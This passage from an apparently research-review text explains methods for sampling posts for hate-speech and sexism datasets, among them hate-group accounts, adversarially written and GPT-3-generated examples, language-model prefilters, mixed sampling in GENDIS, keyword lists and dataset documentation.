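Researchers can also collect text from people or places where they expect hate. ElSherief and colleagues did this for Latent Hatred by collecting tweets from hate groups. Annotators found about 31% of these tweets hateful, although none contained a listed word.

Taking posts from a hateful community doesn't guarantee a high share of hateful text. According to ElSherief and colleagues' comparison of datasets, only 11.3% of the labelled posts from the white-nationalist forum Stormfront were hateful. Members of such forums also chat about ordinary things.

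Collecting harmless and hateful posts from the same accounts prevents a classifier from separating the labels just by recognising who belongs to a hate group. The classifier can still learn the habits of whichever accounts post the most hate.

The method also misses hate from people outside the chosen groups. Keyword-collected data indirectly influenced Latent Hatred, because the classifier used to screen out offensive tweets was trained on Davidson's dataset. Unlike the classifiers used in pooling, this classifier excluded the tweets it flagged instead of selecting them for annotation.

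Vidgen and Derczynski recommend combining methods and collecting text from different periods, places, platforms and types of user. Limiting the number of posts per author, as Arango and colleagues did, is another easy safeguard.

### Examples written by people or models

Some teams write their examples instead of collecting them. Vidgen and Derczynski found four such datasets among the 63 they reviewed. For three, experts in countering hate speech wrote hateful posts about Muslims. For the fourth, children played assigned roles in a cyberbullying scenario at school. Text written for a dataset can cover kinds of abuse that are hard to find, and researchers can share it without breaking a platform's terms, but it isn't necessarily typical of what people post.

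People can also write text to fool a classifier. *Learning from the Worst* (2021), by Bertie Vidgen and colleagues, describes a dataset of about 40,000 entries that trained annotators produced in four rounds. Annotators typed posts that they hoped the classifier would mislabel, and saw how it labelled each one. The team then trained the classifier on the new entries and gave the annotators the improved version to try to fool. About 15,000 entries are slightly altered versions of others, many of them changed just enough to reverse the label. Hateful entries make up 54% of the dataset.

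When annotators write examples to fool a classifier, they look for gaps in its training data, so their examples can supply some of what a keyword list left out. But the examples are limited to what the annotators could think of, and they concentrate on the weaknesses of one classifier.

Language models can produce far more text. Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues created ToxiGen (2022) by giving GPT-3 sentences about a minority group and having it write similar ones. The dataset contains about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 groups. Human annotators checked a subset and labelled 94.5% of its toxic statements as hate speech. When Shukla and colleagues tested AutoMod, Twitch's deployed filter, it missed some of the abuse in ToxiGen.

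In both datasets, the creators chose how common each kind of abuse would be, so neither can be used to estimate how common abuse is on a platform or to predict how many false alarms a classifier will raise there.

### Language models as a first filter

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to read a collection and suggest posts for people to label. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) did this for a dataset of sexism in Arabic YouTube comments. They avoided slur lists because these mainly find explicit abuse.

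The researchers used 32 topic phrases, on subjects such as divorce and women's work, to find 68 videos. They collected all 77,603 comments on the videos and had Llama-3.1-8B label them using a short definition of sexism that included indirect forms. The model labelled 16.8% of the comments sexist. Annotators found little sexism in the early batches, so the team gradually increased the share of comments the model had labelled sexist, which eventually made up 41.9% of the sample. The annotators never saw the model's labels.

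The other 58.1% of the sample consists of comments Llama didn't flag, so annotators can still come across kinds of sexism the model misses. Every comment also had some chance of selection, so researchers can undo the enrichment by weighting each flagged comment as 0.40 (16.8 ÷ 41.9) and every other comment as 1.43 (83.2 ÷ 58.1). The results describe only comments on those 68 videos, though, because the team still used topic words to decide where to look.

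Hakimi and colleagues used a stricter filter. They started with 277,902 comments from the TikTok accounts of six German parties and used Llama-3.3-70B to remove those that didn't concern immigration. This left 25,974 comments and cost $6.14.

To check the filter, the team had another language model, GPT-5.2, read 500 of the rejected comments, and it found none about immigration. This puts the 95% upper limit on the share of rejected comments that are about immigration at 0.6%, or about 1,500 of 251,928. GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 of the comments the filter kept as hostile, so the filter's recall for hostile comments was at least 79% if GPT-5.2 is right. Two language models may well overlook the same allusions, and Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge that human labels would make the check stronger.

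*Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) also uses a model to enrich a human-labelled sample. GPT-5 selected likely positive and negative examples of six kinds of hostility, and two annotators labelled them without seeing its choices. The study uses the sample only to test automatic labelling, not to estimate how common hostility is. This is sensible because GPT-5 largely determined the mix of examples.

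A filter that misses implicit sexism does more harm to a dataset than one that flags harmless comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, often mistook religious advice on modesty for sexism. Such mistakes would remove legitimate comments if the model were used for moderation, but in a filter they would only waste some of the annotators' time. When a filter misses implicit sexism, nobody learns what is missing unless annotators also read some of the rejected comments.

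Language models may also reduce the need to select training posts. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label all 25,974 remaining comments for $28. Classifiers trained on those labels did better than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. The advantage depended on asking separately whether a comment mentions immigrants and whether it portrays them negatively. People still had to label the test comments, so the choice of those comments matters as much as before.

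### Combining samples in GENDIS

A dataset can combine sampling methods. For each country in GENDIS, Koch and colleagues chose 3,200 YouTube comments in three ways, each for a different purpose.

| Part | Comments per country | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matches, up to 20 drawn per word | 1,500 | Collect many comments about gender |
| Random comments | 1,500 | Estimate prevalence and test classifiers on ordinary comments |
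| Comments with no listed word | 200 | Test classifiers on text the list can't find |

The list roughly doubled the share of comments about gender, from 24–35% of random comments to 66% of matches, but it also skewed the sample towards negative ones. Annotators labelled each comment about gender negative, neutral or positive. Among random comments with a clear label, 18% were negative and 67% neutral. In the other two parts combined, where nearly all such comments came from the keyword search, about 58% were negative and 28% neutral. Without the random part, a reader could easily conclude that most talk about gender under these videos is hostile.

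Koch and colleagues could also compare classifiers' scores on the random comments with those on the whole dataset. The better classifiers scored almost the same on both when deciding whether a comment concerns gender, but scores for judging its attitude changed more. The keyword matches had made SetFit, a small classifier trained on the labelled comments, look almost equal to GPT-5.4, then a frontier model. On random comments, SetFit's macro F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.64, while GPT-5.4's fell from 0.64 to 0.53.

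For hate speech, the random part has to be much larger. Tonneau and colleagues spent about five sixths of their labels on random tweets, which they kept for testing, and trained on the keyword and active-learning samples. This division is sensible because a classifier can learn from an enriched sample, but estimating how often it will be right in practice requires a random one.

### The case for keeping keywords

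A good keyword list is still one of the most efficient ways to find hateful posts. The table compares how many posts annotators would have to label to find 1,000 hateful ones. The definitions of hate differ, so only large differences in the counts are meaningful.

| Method | Share hateful | Posts to label for 1,000 hateful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list, Nigerian tweets | 33% | 3,000 |
| Hate groups' accounts, Latent Hatred | 31% | 3,300 |
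| Active learning, Nigerian tweets | 25% | 4,000 |
| Pooling | 14.1% | 7,100 |
| Slur list, Davidson's dataset | 5.8% | 17,300 |
| Weak classifier, English competition data | 4.3% | 23,500 |
| Random, Nigerian tweets | 0.16% | 625,000 |

The two keyword lists differ by a factor of almost six, probably in part because only the Nigerian team limited the number of tweets per word. A keyword search saves effort only if researchers sample the matches carefully.

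Keyword search also takes almost no computing, even for very large collections. Hakimi and colleagues paid about 22 dollars per million comments for their filter. At that rate, running a language model on the 100 million Nigerian tweets would cost 2,200 dollars, and running it on the 1.7 billion comments behind GENDIS would cost about 38,000. A team with that much text might use keywords or a random draw to reduce it before paying for a model.

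In some languages, keyword search is the only practical way to start. Pooling needs existing datasets, which the team that used it for hate speech says may be lacking in Amharic and Armenian. Active learning doesn't need existing datasets, but it does need a few hateful posts to begin, and searching for known slurs is an easy way to find them. The Nigerian team started this way. People who know a language well can write a short list of slurs well before there is a trained classifier for that language.

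Keyword lists are also transparent. Anyone can read the 89 Nigerian hate words and notice that "idiot" is there but "idiotic" isn't. Finding a similar gap in 25 classifiers would take experiments. The same list and matching rule will also return the same posts from the same archive years later, though a search on a live platform is less repeatable because users and moderators delete posts. A company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time, as Google is doing with Perspective.

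Finally, some research is about the words themselves. Chance and colleagues studied how people use three slurs, so posts without those slurs were irrelevant. For a question like this, a keyword search finds almost all the relevant posts, apart from those with unusual spellings, while nearly all the posts annotators labeled in a random sample would be irrelevant.

### What a dataset should document

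Dataset creators can't remove every bias, but they can give other researchers the information to detect bias and sometimes correct it. Most of the items below are easy to record during collection and difficult or impossible to reconstruct later.

| What to record | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| The complete keyword list, its version and the matching rule | Repeat the search and count hateful posts with no listed word |
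| Matches and sampled posts for each word | Correct for common words or for a cap |
| How each post entered the dataset, and its chance of selection | Separate the random part and estimate prevalence |
| Name, version, training data, prompt and threshold of any model that chose posts | Judge which kinds of abuse it may have missed |
| Labels for some of the posts that the method rejected | Estimate recall |
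| The date and an anonymous author number for each post | Check whether one event or a few people dominate |
| Definitions, instructions, the context shown and every annotator's answer | Compare labels across datasets and study disagreement |

Koch and colleagues record every listed word that each sampled comment contains and publish the prompt they used to expand their list. Few older datasets are documented as thoroughly. Vidgen and Derczynski found detailed annotation guidelines for only 16 of 63 datasets and none for 27. They found detailed information about the annotators for 12. They recommend publishing a data statement, a standard description of where the text came from, who wrote it and who labelled it.

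The description also has to match the published file. Founta's paper describes 80,000 tweets, but the online dataset has about 100,000 because the team collected another 20,000 after publication. The pooling team learned this only by asking, and also found about 8,000 duplicates. This could explain some of the conflicting counts for the dataset.

Other datasets shrink because many teams, to comply with Twitter's terms, publish only labels and tweet IDs, and users have to download the text themselves. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one such dataset lost more than 60% of its content within a year. Abusive tweets tend to disappear faster than harmless ones, and openly abusive tweets probably go first. If teams record how many posts originally had each label and how many contained each keyword, later users can see what is missing.
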